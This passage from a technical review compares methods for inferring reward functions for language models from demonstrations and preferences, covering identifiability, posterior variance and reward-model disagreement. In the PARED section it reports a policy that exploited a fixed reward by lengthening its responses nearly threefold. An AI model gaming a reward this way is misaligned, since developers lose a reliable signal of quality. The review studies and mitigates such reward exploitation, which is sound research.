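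How much this affects *The Alignment Auditor* depends on the correlations among the differences Δφ. Rescaling each hidden feature separately leaves these correlations unchanged. Bou and colleagues don't report the correlations or the number of pairs. With fewer than 2,048 pairs, some directions in weight space would have received no information. A full covariance matrix for 2,048 weights has about two million distinct entries, which is small enough to compute on an ordinary machine. Its eigenvalues would show which combinations of weights are still as uncertain as they were under the prior.

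The paper's tests of uncertainty on unusual text rely on the same approximation. The variance of the reward for a completion had a correlation of 0.989 with the completion's distance from the training data. Bou and colleagues conclude that the learner's variance identifies inputs for which its reward is unreliable. In a factorised posterior, however, that variance is Σᵢ φᵢ²σᵢ², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of weight i. After rescaling, a typical training text has features near zero, so a text far from the training data gets a large variance almost automatically. The prior would produce much the same pattern before the learner had seen any pairs.

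The variance can still be a useful warning. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant marker words into prompts, the variance distinguished the marked examples from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88. The AUROC was 0.63 to 0.70 for the posterior mean and little better than chance for the toxicity classifier's own score. The researchers didn't test the prior variance on the same task, so it is unclear how much the learned posterior contributed.

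### A reward with eight named features

Wiliński and colleagues' method, PARED, describes each response by eight named features rather than thousands of unnamed ones. The eight are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the shares of five topics, and length. PARED fits a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own responses, using these features, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is the log of the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration. Adult and child audiences have separate rewards.

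Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, not people. Wiliński and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 or 4,000 of them. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model to the original, excluding ties.

| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| PARED only | 64.6% | 72.1% |
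| Imitation, then PARED | 65.5% | 85.8% |

More demonstrations helped every method. But the gains are in response quality, and PARED fits one reward per audience rather than a posterior over rewards, so the table doesn't show whether 4,000 demonstrations left fewer plausible rewards than 500.

A reward can fit the demonstrations and still fail, as an experiment on length shows. In the version that starts from imitation, the researchers fitted the reward once and kept it fixed. This reward favoured long responses, and the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens during training, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the reward nearly always scored the model's responses above held-out demonstrations. When the researchers kept refitting the reward against the model's latest responses, the average length stayed near 648 tokens, and the final model's win rate was 85.8%, compared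 with 58.1% under the fixed reward.

The refitting used the same demonstrations throughout but changed the set of alternatives. Responses that were too long provided the missing contrast. This supports the view that varied conditions matter more than additional demonstrations of the same kind. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the fixed and refitted rewards performed about equally well.

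Naming the features makes a reward easier to inspect, but it doesn't make the weights unique. The five topic shares always add up to 1, so the products of length and each share add up to length. Lowering the coefficient on length by any amount and raising the coefficients on all five products by the same amount therefore leaves every score unchanged. There are nine independent changes of this sort, and only the penalty on large coefficients, which acts like a prior, selects one solution. The length coefficients of 2.57 for adults and 3.75 for children depend partly on that penalty.

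The classifier can also detect signs of which model wrote a text. It distinguished GPT-5.1's demonstrations from a different model's responses with an AUROC of 0.875. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one without, the AUROC fell to 0.676. The writer's style is correlated with the intended objective in this data, and adding demonstrations from the same writer would not separate them.

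### Rewards for every token

Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Their model produces a mean and standard deviation for the reward at every point in a text. They fit it with a version of AVRIL, which keeps the rewards consistent with the estimated values of successive tokens.

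The learned rewards were tested on pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one. The table shows how often each reward agreed with those people's choices, for models that started from GPT-2.

| Data | Standard Bradley–Terry reward | Their method, both responses | Their method, better responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 70.0% | 70.3% | 70.5% |
| Helpfulness | 69.4% | 72.4% | 69.8% |
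| Summaries | 59.3% | 61.8% | 62.1% |

The last column is the closest to learning from plain demonstrations, since the method never saw a rejected response during training. Its accuracy is surprisingly good, but accuracy depends only on the mean reward, as does Cai and colleagues' reinforcement learning. They don't report how wide the reward distributions were or how the width changed with more data. The distributions may be too narrow, since AVRIL was overconfident in the grid-world comparison with ValueWalk and QVIRL.

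Rewarding every token also brings back the ambiguity from potential shaping. On the track with three positions, assuming that the reward depended only on position removed this ambiguity. The same assumption doesn't help with text, because each state contains the whole text so far, including the previous state. A reward that depends only on the state can therefore reproduce any shaping term, and we can't tell from the demonstrations how the total reward is divided among the tokens.

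### Several rewards from the same data

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) compares several rewards fitted to the same data. The researchers inferred rewards from two Pythia models that RLHF had made less toxic. They looked for a reward that scores non-toxic texts above toxic ones by a clear margin. For the smaller model, they saved the reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of the saved rewards classified toxic text about equally well but assigned quite different scores. Some gave non-toxic text large positive scores, while others gave toxic text large negative scores.

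Joselowitz and colleagues suggest that these rewards reflect different human preferences that a developer could choose among. But some of the differences may be harmless, because subtracting a constant from every score turns a reward for non-toxic text into a penalty for toxic text without changing which text scores higher. The eight rewards came from successive stages of one training run, so they are not samples from a posterior, and their spread doesn't measure how many other rewards would fit.

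In a simpler test, the same researchers used 500 short sentences that ended in either a toxic or a non-toxic adjective. Adding toxic examples while keeping the non-toxic ones fixed raised the learned reward's precision from 64% to as much as 74%. Precision fell when they instead added non-toxic examples and kept the toxic ones fixed. The researchers suggest that many of the extra non-toxic examples were too similar to provide new information.

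In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data with identical settings. The models gave clearly different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Different scores on a single answer are weak evidence that the models disagree about which responses are better, because preference data don't fix the zero point of a reward. Two models can give different scores to every response to a prompt and still rank the responses identically.

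They then used the variance among the ten models to make training more cautious. For a response with average score R̂ and variance σ², their ideal policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(R̂(x, y) / (βσ²(x, y))),

where π₀ is the original model and β here sets how closely the new policy stays to it. The new policy therefore moves less towards responses on which the reward models disagree. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 versions of GPT-2 with this rule and 80 without it, and judged them with a larger reward model. The estimated chance of ending up worse than the original model was 5% with the rule and 29% without it, while the average scores were about the same.

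Disagreement between reward models can therefore be a useful warning even if it is not a posterior. But the theory behind the rule assumes that each score equals the true reward plus independent random noise. Ten models trained on the same comparisons can share an error, such as a preference for longer answers, and their wrong scores would then seem certain because the models agree.
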